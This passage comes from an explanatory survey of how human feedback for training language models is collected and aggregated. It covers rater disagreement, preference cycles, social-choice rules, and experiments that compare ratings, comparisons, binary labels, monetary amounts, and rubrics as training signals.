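A tie button avoids this problem but doesn't show why a rater pressed it. The high tie rate between well-matched models suggests that many ties mean "about equally good". But two models can also win equally often because one is more accurate and the other kinder, and some raters may call a tie because they can't weigh accuracy against kindness.

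### Disagreement between raters

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgements behind two datasets previously released with only combined judgements. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these scores into preferences. Raters preferred different responses in 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

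The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several causes. The table lists those that applied to at least a tenth of the disputed pairs in one of the datasets:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
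| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in what people want, not from mistakes. The rate of disagreement alone can't establish this. If four raters had the same preferences but each pressed the wrong button one time in ten, 34 per cent of pairs would still get at least one dissenting vote.

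Pairs where some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other are better evidence, because they are less likely to result from a slip of the finger. They made up 11 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2. The list of causes also supports the conclusion, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. When three of the researchers independently classified the same pairs, their agreement was moderate (about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

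A reward model's scores give little sign that people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most saw a tie. It was 1.34 where raters strongly preferred opposite responses, which is closer to the figure for agreement. Reinforcement learning with this reward model would therefore push the language model firmly towards one side of a dispute. Reward models that predicted a range of scores were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

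### Asking the same rater again

Asking the same person twice is one way to separate error from difference of opinion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses that used stored information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference between these rates could be due to chance, but the researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their models.

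We would expect a repeat rate of 68 per cent from people who give their usual answer 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even if four such raters had identical usual answers, they would all choose the same response in only 41 per cent of pairs, which is more disagreement than MultiPref contains. We can't infer how consistent MultiPref's raters were from ten people doing a different task, but the calculation shows that individual raters' inconsistency alone could produce a lot of apparent disagreement between them.

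In the largest of these repeat studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years of life to be gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The researchers recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions over up to two weeks, and analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Each session had 60 choices. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered each time so that people would not recognise the cases.

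Participants departed from their usual choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. At 20 per cent, two answers from the same person to the same case differ 32 per cent of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when their other answers suggested the choice was close, and when they took longer to decide.

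Keswani and colleagues tested for lasting change by fitting a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checking how often a person's models from different sessions made the same predictions. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the effect was weak, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and time. Random error of a constant size would make the models differ even if a person's views never changed, but it would not make them differ more when the sessions were further apart.

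People changed in different ways. Those whose answers to the repeated cases were steadier than the median relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of reading. Another 153 people, who were unsteady on both measures, seemed to change the weight they gave to each fact from session to session. The measure of this change adds up all past changes, so it can only grow, and its steep rise is partly a result of how it is calculated.

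These differences affect how well an AI system can predict people's choices. Neural networks trained separately on each participant's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. In three of four tests, a network trained on one session also made more errors as time passed for the unsteady group.

When a person changes their answer, developers should presumably train on the later answer if the person has thought further about the choice, and on the earlier one if the person was tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices doesn't show which happened, and recommend asking people for their reasons. Their participants were not doctors and no patient's life was at stake, so professionals making real decisions may change their answers less often, or for other reasons.

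### Cycles in one judge's answers

Unsteady answers also produce cycles. A rater who tosses a coin for each of three comparisons will produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. A rater who holds A ≻ B ≻ D but departs from that ranking in 20 per cent of comparisons will produce a cycle 16 per cent of the time. If the rater departs from it in only 6 per cent of comparisons, the figure falls to 5.6 per cent. A count of cycles therefore means little unless we know how often the rater gives the same answer when a comparison is repeated.

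People sometimes choose in cycles. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people made intransitive choices even though they accepted transitivity as a rule for rational choice. This happens especially when there are many options and the situation changes as people choose.

Large datasets of human preferences can't always show whether people's views of chatbot responses are cyclic too. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers from existing collections. The largest of these, SHP-2, infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. It counts a later comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment got the higher score. Because the preferred comment always has the higher score, these pairs can't form a cycle,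 whatever the voters thought. Jahan and colleagues tested transitivity in model judges but not in people.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in the judgements of two OpenAI models. For each instruction, the judge compared the responses of three language models in pairs. They showed every pair in both orders, ran each order twice and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4 to 8.5 per cent of instructions, with the highest rate when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21 to 23 per cent, close to the rate for coin tosses.

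Much of this came from position bias, a tendency to favour the response shown first or the one shown second. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the order changed at least one preference on more than 96 per cent of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were less common on the instructions where order made no difference, but they still occurred. Xu and colleagues suggest that when responses are close in quality, the judge applies different criteria to different pairs, which can produce a cycle as in rock–paper–scissors. Such cycles would be real rather than caused by presentation order, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

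Giving the judge a checklist slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, and letting it call ties increased both. Both judges are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive preferences in 10.8 per cent of cases with a small Llama 3 model, but they counted every case where A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C. That would include ties between A and C, so the figure isn't a rate of cycles.

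The cycles nearly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions. Among 20 language models, they found no three that beat one another in a cycle. But they did find win rates that no set of Bradley–Terry scores could reproduce. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but it won 72 per cent. Score gaps can fail to add up in this way even without a cycle.

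Whether developers should keep a cycle depends on its cause. Huang and colleagues built a model that can represent cycles, but such a model would also learn those that come from position bias. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the data used to train model judges. Rodemann and colleagues would stop cycles from entering the data at all, because they regard people's cycles as lapses that an AI system shouldn't imitate. After each answer, their procedure works out which other preferences follow from it and never asks about those pairs.

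The procedure guarantees a transitive result, but the result can depend on the order of the questions. Suppose a rater would answer A ≻ B, B ≻ D and D ≻ A. If the procedure starts with the first two questions, it infers A ≻ D and ranks A highest. If it starts with the last two, it infers B ≻ A and ranks B highest. In both cases it skips the third question, so the developer doesn't learn that the rater's answers conflict.

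### When consistent raters form a cycle together

A judge may also produce cycles by switching between consistent orders. Suppose that for each comparison a language model picks one of two orders at random, A ≻ B ≻ D or B ≻ D ≻ A, with equal probability. A quarter of the time it will answer A ≻ B, B ≻ D and D ≻ A, which is a cycle, though neither order contains one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that mixing answers from different orders may explain apparent cycles in language models' preferences, and uses a statistical model to recover the separate orders. A person who reads one pair as an editor and the next as a friend could produce a cycle in the same way.

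With several people, as in the earlier example of three equal groups of raters, a cycle can appear even if nobody ever changes their mind. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in 1785. Suppose that three raters rank the four responses to the short story as follows:

| Rater | Order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C |
| 2 | B ≻ D ≻ A ≻ C |
| 3 | D ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C |

Two of the three raters prefer the blunt response A to the kind response B, two prefer B to the general advice D, and two prefer D to A. Whichever of these a developer chooses, two of the three raters would prefer the same alternative. If three raters ranked three responses at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6 per cent.

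A reward model trained on these judgements gives A, B and D the same score, so it predicts an even split on pairs where the vote was two to one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that how the votes are processed before training also matters. Keeping every vote gives the Borda count's ranking, as explained earlier. But many developers store only the majority's choice for each pair, and the model then ranks responses by how many pairs they win. In the earlier example, where 60 per cent of raters held A ≻ B ≻ D and 40 per cent held B ≻ D ≻ A, this puts A on top instead of B.

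Another option is to choose at random, as Nash learning from human feedback does when it gives each response in such a cycle a one-third chance. Voting theorists call this kind of mixture a maximal lottery, and Halpern and colleagues regard it as a record of the unresolved disagreement. However, when one response beats every other by even a narrow majority, the lottery always picks that response, so it doesn't show that a minority disagreed.

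### Keeping only the pairs on which everyone agrees

Developers could instead keep only the unanimous preferences. The three raters agree only on A ≻ C, B ≻ C and D ≻ C. If each rater is consistent, the unanimous preferences always form a partial order. If everybody prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then everybody also prefers X to Z, so the unanimous preferences are transitive and can't contain a cycle.

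Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, propose a standard for AI systems that affect a whole society. A system meets it if none of its choices contradicts a preference that everyone shares. Since few preferences are unanimous, they would also accept near-universal agreement, for example that it is good to save lives. Larger groups will usually have fewer preferences in common.

If unanimity is relaxed, the result may not be a partial order, a problem they don't discuss. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent. Six raters hold A ≻ B ≻ D, two hold B ≻ D ≻ A and two hold D ≻ A ≻ B. Eight of the ten prefer A to B and eight prefer B to D, but only six prefer A to D, so the third preference, which transitivity requires, is missing. A threshold of two thirds also allows Condorcet's cycle.

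Strict unanimity has the opposite weakness, since one careless answer removes a pair. If each of ten raters gives the common answer 90 per cent of the time, all ten will agree on only 35 per cent of pairs. Rodemann and colleagues add that the method wastes information when raters' rankings come from underlying scores. A rater who slightly prefers A can block a preference for B that everyone else holds strongly. They suggest collecting signs of how strongly raters feel along with their preferences.

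For the short story, the agreed pairs rule out the mockery but don't help the chatbot choose among the other three responses. Korinek and Balwit distinguish cases where people disagree about an outcome but agree that a system's operator should be free to decide, as with the design of a new product, from cases where any choice will be contentious. They see settling the contentious cases as a task for governance.

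Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model may rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other, because the model has to fit all comparisons with one set of parameters. Suppose a reward model can use only the length of a response. If raters prefer the longer response in most pairs but all prefer the shorter one in a particular pair, the model will still rank the longer one higher in that pair. The proof covers models that calculate the score as a weighted sum of fixed features, and later work extended it to richer models.

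### Values without a common measure

Some philosophers argue that a person sometimes has no ranking of the options, not even an unsteady one, because the goods in a choice can be too different to weigh against each other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on this work, including Ruth Chang's, to argue that no single score can fully represent human preferences. Its example is a person who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. It also cites empirical studies from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete.

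The person must either stay or go, and a chatbot must send some response, but neither has to judge the chosen option to be better. Tan and colleagues separate choosing from judging by dividing a decision into three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another where possible, and finally acts on the resulting ordering, even if it leaves some options unranked against each other. For the short story, A is ahead on accuracy and B is ahead on kindness after the first stage. If the writer has asked for frank criticism, the second stage may favour A. If nothing in the request settles the matter, A and B remain unranked, and in the third stage the chatbot can send either response or ask the writer what they want.

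The reply is stronger when a system makes a series of choices. In an earlier example, the rater preferred B to a version of D that opened with a compliment, but could not rank A against either. A chatbot that revises its draft whenever the new one is not worse could go from B to A and then to that version of D, ending with a worse response than it started with. It can avoid this by comparing each new draft with all the previous ones. Giving each response a single score would also prevent this, but it would rank A against B and D when the rater did not.

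It is harder to tell from data whether a particular pair is incomparable. A tie may mean that a rater found the responses equal, noticed no difference or gave up. Disagreement between two raters is also weak evidence of incomparability, because each may have a complete ranking. Halpern and colleagues note that if every rater makes only one comparison, an exactly even split could come from indifferent raters or from two groups with firm, opposite preferences. In both cases, the raters can compare the responses.

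Unsteady answers are ambiguous too. Someone may choose A one day and B the next because they can't weigh accuracy against kindness but have to answer anyway, or because they think A and B are almost equally good. Keswani and colleagues found less steady answers when the facts about the two patients conflicted, which fits both explanations. The small-improvement test described earlier could help to tell them apart.

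## Training experiments that replace one form with another

Researchers have trained similar models on different forms of feedback to find out which form produces the better chatbot. Such an experiment isolates the effect of the form only if the items, the raters, the amount of data and the loss function are the same for each model. The loss function is the hardest to keep constant, because each form usually has its own.

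The amount of data is also hard to define. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) studies six types of feedback on sequences of actions and describes each as a choice from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two sequences, and a rating is a choice of a number from a fixed range. A correction is a choice among all the changes a person could make to a sequence, and a demonstration is a choice among all possible sequences. (The other two types attach judgements to descriptions of states and actions.) A hundred demonstrations are as many answers as a hundred comparisons, but each demonstration selects from vastly more options. Researchers can equalise the number of answers, the raters' time or the number of responses the raters read, and each of these measures may favour a different form.

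### Amounts of money and plain choices

Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model, also tested whether the missing information matters in practice. They collected CardinalPrefs, a dataset of more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's early data and Chatbot Arena. Raters ranked the better response first and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. For part of the data, raters instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

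Five raters, some undergraduates and some freelancers who had judged chatbots before, each rated a different part of the training data. On a small separate set, they agreed about 67 per cent of the time. They reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing a winner. They never paid the amounts they named, but Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that found no major difference between stated and real payments.

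Whitfill and Slocum adapted DPO to train on the amounts. Cardinal DPO (CDPO) uses a squared error to move the gap between the two responses' log-ratios towards the amount the rater entered. They checked the data by measuring how well the gaps from each method predicted the amounts on held-out pairs. CDPO's mean squared error was 55.92 per cent lower than DPO's, which they take as evidence that the amounts contain information that choices lack.

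This test favours CDPO, which was trained to make squared errors small. Suppose the held-out amounts were all 1, in favour of one response or the other at random. A model that always predicted a gap of 0 would have a mean squared error of 1. A model that predicted a gap of 1 in favour of a randomly chosen response would be right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, for a mean squared error of 2, although neither model can identify the preferred response better than chance. DPO's loss always rewards a wider gap, so some of its error may come from predicting wide gaps rather than from being worse at identifying the preferred response.

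Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because their distribution is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. But the model's logistic curve describes the noise when people compare the same two responses repeatedly, not the distribution of gaps across different pairs.

Their first training experiment is small but comes closest to testing the theorem. It used two models that differed on only three prompts, so a rater could see every difference and judge which model was better overall. The rater also chose a winner and named an amount for each prompt. Training then adjusted a single number, the proportion in which the two models were mixed. As with the accurate and polished models in the earlier example, DPO favours the model with two small wins, while CDPO can favour the one with a single large win.

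In 401 trials, CDPO favoured the model that the rater preferred, or one the rater thought equally good, 90.27 per cent of the time, against 83.29 per cent for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 trials. The percentages imply that the rater called the models equal in 12 of these, preferred CDPO's choice in 32 and preferred DPO's in 4. Both methods used the same items, raters and number of judgements. However, a rater who has just written down three amounts may add them up to choose a model. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs and expanded this one after promising early results, and choosing a design this way can exaggerate an effect.

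The second experiment simulated raters with a reward model, which scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. Its scores counted as the truth. CDPO received the exact difference between the two scores, while DPO received only which response scored higher. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, CDPO raised the average true score by about 50 per cent more than DPO did. It did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO would still be better with a tenth of the data, but these figures support that claim only down to about a seventh of the data. Real raters' estimates of how much better one response is are also much noisier than exact scores.

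In the third experiment, they trained the same Mistral model on CardinalPrefs itself. The first five rows of the table show how often each method ranked two held-out responses correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important the difference between each pair of responses was and whether it was one of substance or style. The last row is from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests on which a model judge compares a chatbot's responses with GPT-4's.

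| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by the rater's amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better where the amounts were large and worse on style, as one would expect if it gives more weight to the important cases. On tests with fixed answers, such as MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

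Neither method learned much about the held-out pairs, since random guessing would rank 50 per cent of them correctly. The results also changed greatly with β, the weight that limits how far training moves the model. At β = 0.01, CDPO ranked 65 per cent of pairs correctly and DPO 50 per cent. At β = 0.25, both ranked 34 per cent correctly, which is worse than chance. The lead on Arena-Hard amounts to about ten of the 500 requests.

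CDPO and DPO differ in their losses as well as their labels. If every amount were 1, CDPO would become the squared loss of identity preference optimisation (IPO). Training with IPO on the same pairs would therefore show how much of the improvement comes from the amounts and how much from the squared error, but Whitfill and Slocum compared CDPO only with DPO.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

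The best-matched test of ratings against comparisons is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which released comparisons that raters had made alongside the ratings in HelpSteer2. For each prompt, three to five people rated two responses on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They then chose one of six degrees of preference, three in favour of each response, and wrote down their reasons. They could reject both responses but couldn't choose a tie.

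The same raters judged the same items in both forms. But they compared each pair of responses just after scoring both, which probably made the two forms agree more than they otherwise would have. The correlation between the strength of preference and the gap in helpfulness ratings was 0.90. The comparisons still added information, because when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

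The reward models trained on comparisons and those trained on ratings did not get quite the same amount of data. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar comparisons of each pair. They dropped 10 per cent of the pairs because these three still differed too much, and another 22 per cent because the average rounded to zero. The comparison models made one pass through the remaining 6,766 training pairs, while the rating models made two passes through HelpSteer2.

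All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two responses the higher score.

| Training data | Loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Squared error | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | Squared error | 92.4 |
| Comparisons | Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
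| Comparisons | Bradley–Terry multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Squared error, then multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the form matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the raters' answers. The best models for each form differed by only 0.3 points, less than the sampling error of about half a point for a test this size. The researchers also chose which saved version of each model to report by its RewardBench score, so small differences may be due to luck.

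Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the highest score in the table. The reverse order gave 92.2, less than ratings alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in scale. The ratings run from 0 to 4, but a model trained on comparisons can produce scores from about −35 to 5, so its errors are very large when training on ratings begins.

The scale also affects what developers can do with a reward model. A model trained on ratings might give a response a 3, which means "mostly helpful" on the raters' scale. For the best model trained on comparisons, a response with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. That score can be interpreted only alongside the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore discard all responses below a fixed standard if they use the model trained on ratings, but not if they use the one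 trained on comparisons.

Wang and colleagues found that training on the raters' written reasons didn't help. A language model trained to read both responses and write a justification before naming the better one scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a version trained only to name the better one.

Wang and colleagues also converted the original ratings into pairs and trained on those in place of the comparisons. This comes close to isolating the form, because the responses, raters and loss were the same. The amounts of data were similar too, since the ratings identified a winner for 73 per cent of pairs and the comparisons for 78 per cent. As the second stage of reward-model training, the converted ratings gave a score of 92.9, against 93.7 for the comparisons. The differences were larger when the researchers trained a chatbot with DPO:

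| Training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 |
| Ratings converted to pairs | 47.7 | 32.6 | 8.61 |
| Comparisons | 52.8 | 40.4 | 8.66 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both measure how often a model judge prefers the chatbot's response to a fixed alternative. For MT-Bench, the judge scores each response from 1 to 10. Training on comparisons gave better results than training on converted ratings on all three tests, though the difference on MT-Bench was very small. But both chatbots scored lower on Arena-Hard than the starting model did, so on that test the comparisons only did less harm than the converted ratings.

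### Thumbs up and thumbs down from existing pairs

In 2024 Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO, which trains on pairs, with KTO, which trains on binary labels. They made the binary labels from existing pairs rather than collecting new ones, marking each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. Both methods therefore trained on the same items, judged by the same raters, and each pair gave KTO two examples.

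They trained copies of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one pass through UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) and general knowledge (MMLU).

| Training | Mathematics | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
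| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
| KTO with a DPO-shaped loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 |

KTO was far better than DPO at mathematics and reasoning, but worse on a multilingual question-answering test (31.2 against 36.5). The last row suggests that the binary form is not the main reason for KTO's advantage. In that run, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the binary labels but replaced KTO's loss, which has an upper limit, with one that grows without limit, as DPO's does. KTO then lost most of its advantage in mathematics and all of it in reasoning. UltraFeedback's pairs also come from a language model's ratings of single responses, so Ethayarajh and colleagues were converting relative judgements back into absolute ones.

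*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tests whether KTO depends on having both responses from each pair by removing up to 90 per cent of the desirable examples from a Llama model's training data. KTO still beat DPO when the remaining desirable examples were given more weight. The paper also reports training Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with human judgements, using only one response per prompt, which left KTO with 72 per cent less data. With GPT-4 as the judge, this version of KTO beat the dataset's reference responses 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for KTO on all the data and 60.0 per cent for DPO. These differences are within the margins of error.

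KTO's lead over DPO was larger when people were the judges. Workers preferred the KTO model's response to the reference in 72.9 per cent of 214 cases, and the DPO model's in 62.1 per cent. An advantage from binary labels can therefore appear in pairwise tests.

Even with one response per prompt, each label came from a comparison, so the experiments don't show how well KTO would do with labels from raters who judged each response on its own.

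Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback is already binary, especially if good and bad examples are unequal in number. For paired feedback, they expect DPO to do better if the judgements contain few errors and contradictions, and KTO if they contain many. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) draws on KTO for language models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right.

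### More grades and more ties

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, varied the number of answers available in a comparison. They trained reward models on the same pairs with the same loss, changing only the labels. A strong existing reward model gave the probability that one response was better. They generated labels from that probability with two levels (a winner), three (with ties) and five (with slight preferences), and also used the exact probability as a label.

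Suppose the probability that A is better than B is 0.8. With two label levels, the label is 1 (A wins) 80 per cent of the time and 0 otherwise. With three, it is 1 for 60 per cent of the time and 0.5 (a tie) otherwise. With five, it is always 0.8, which stands for "slightly better". The label averages 0.8 in each case, but its variance falls from 0.16 with two levels to 0.06 with three and 0 with five.

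The researchers trained two small models, with five runs for each type of label. On pairs like those in the training data, all versions were about equally accurate. On RewardBench, which contains other kinds of pairs, the differences were clearer:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

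Most of the improvement came from allowing ties, and going from three levels to five added less than a point. But the finer labels were less noisy by design, so although the experiment shows that less noisy labels make a better reward model, it doesn't show that people answer less noisily when they have more options.

Liu and colleagues assume that changing the scale doesn't change raters' average answer. To make the labels fit this assumption, they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would prefer the response. This gives the grade a definite numerical meaning, but it asks raters to estimate other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. A rater might accurately estimate how many people prefer the blunt response A while strongly preferring it themselves.

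In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties. On pairs like those in the training data, having some ties raised accuracy by up to two points. On RewardBench the results were uneven:

| Share of ties | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
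| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Training only on ties failed, since a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score. But models trained on 75 per cent ties were about as accurate as models trained without ties, even though they had only a quarter as many comparisons with a winner to learn from.

Ties made a larger difference to the models' confidence. A model that always predicts an even chance has a loss of 0.69 on these tests. Without ties, Gemma correctly ranked 93.6 per cent of the pairs similar to its training data, but its loss was 6.48 because its predicted probabilities were far too extreme. With 25 per cent ties, the loss fell to 0.60. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gap between scores as well as their order, so this improvement could matter more than a point of accuracy. However, Liu and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with these reward models.

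Wang and colleagues did the reverse with human data. They forbade ties, then dropped every pair whose average preference rounded to zero. The two approaches don't necessarily conflict. In the simulation, a tie becomes more likely as the true probability gets closer to even, and the labels match that probability on average. But an average of zero in HelpSteer2-Preference could come from three raters who disagree about which response is better, and a developer may not want to teach a model that such responses are equally good.

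### Checklists of yes-or-no criteria

Developers can also break an absolute judgement into parts. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a response, each with a yes-or-no answer and a weight. The answers usually come from a language model, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here c_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if not, and w_k is that criterion's weight. A rubric score is therefore a sum of binary absolute judgements. For the short story, a rubric might have three criteria:

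| Criterion | Weight | A | B | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what is wrong with the ending | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Praises something specific | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is considerate | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0 |

Unlike a single thumbs up, the separate answers show why a response was good. They also show when every response to a prompt is poor, which comparisons can't. However, B gets no credit for hinting at the problem with the ending, because a criterion has no middle grade.

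The weights involve stronger assumptions than the answers. Adding them up assumes that meeting one criterion is worth the same whether or not the response meets the others, but praise might be worth less in a response that never mentions the ending. Adding the weights also lets several small merits make up for one serious fault, unless that fault's weight is larger than the others combined. If the developers added "is polite" to the list, kindness would count twice, though nobody had decided it mattered more.

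The ratios between the weights must also be meaningful. If explaining the ending had a weight of 5 instead of 3, A would score 0.56 and B 0.44, so A would come first. A rater who refused to weigh accuracy against kindness would give no basis for choosing between 3 and 5. Dividing by the total weight also assumes that a perfect response is worth the same on every prompt. A rubric for a medical question and one for a spelling question both have a maximum of 1, so the scores don't show which prompt matters more. Whitfill and Slocum collected valuations in money to supply this information.

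Wang and colleagues' reward model for five qualities had the same problem, though with ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. To combine its five outputs, they tried weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept those that worked best on RewardBench. Even with weights chosen on that benchmark, the combination scored 92.4 on it, against 93.0 for the model that predicted only helpfulness, so the separate judgements, which make a reward easier to inspect, didn't make this one more accurate.

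### Whether the form, the data or the loss makes the difference

Few of these experiments changed only the form. In the table, "same loss" means both sides used the same formula, so only the labels differed.

| Experiment | Raters | Same amount of data | Same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts and choices (Whitfill and Slocum) | Same people | Yes | No |
| Ratings and comparisons (Wang and colleagues) | Same people | No | No |
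| Converted ratings and comparisons (Wang and colleagues) | Same people | Nearly | Yes |
| Binary labels and pairs (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | Same judgements, relabelled | Yes | No |
| Two to five levels (Liu and colleagues) | Simulated | Yes | Yes |

The results consistently show that discarding the strength of a preference hurts performance. Reward models improved when Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by strength and when Liu and colleagues used finer labels, and CDPO did better on the pairs with large amounts. But strength helps only if the loss uses it well. The margin loss included the same strength information as the multiplied loss, yet scored no higher than the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. When Wang and colleagues used the three losses in DPO, the chatbots scored 52.6, 52.8 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, which is effectively a tie.

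The quality of the data mattered at least as much as its form. The score of Wang and colleagues' best reward model fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when they kept the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, and to 92.3 when they used all the raters' answers instead of the three most similar. Replacing the comparisons with converted ratings lowered the score by only 0.8 points.

The training algorithm made a far larger difference. Using the same reward model, Wang and colleagues trained one chatbot with PPO, which scored 58.6 on Arena-Hard, and another with REINFORCE, which scored 85.0. Part of that gap may reflect how well each algorithm was tuned, and models later than these, which date from 2024, may respond differently. Still, a developer who compares two forms of feedback using different algorithms could easily confuse the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the feedback.

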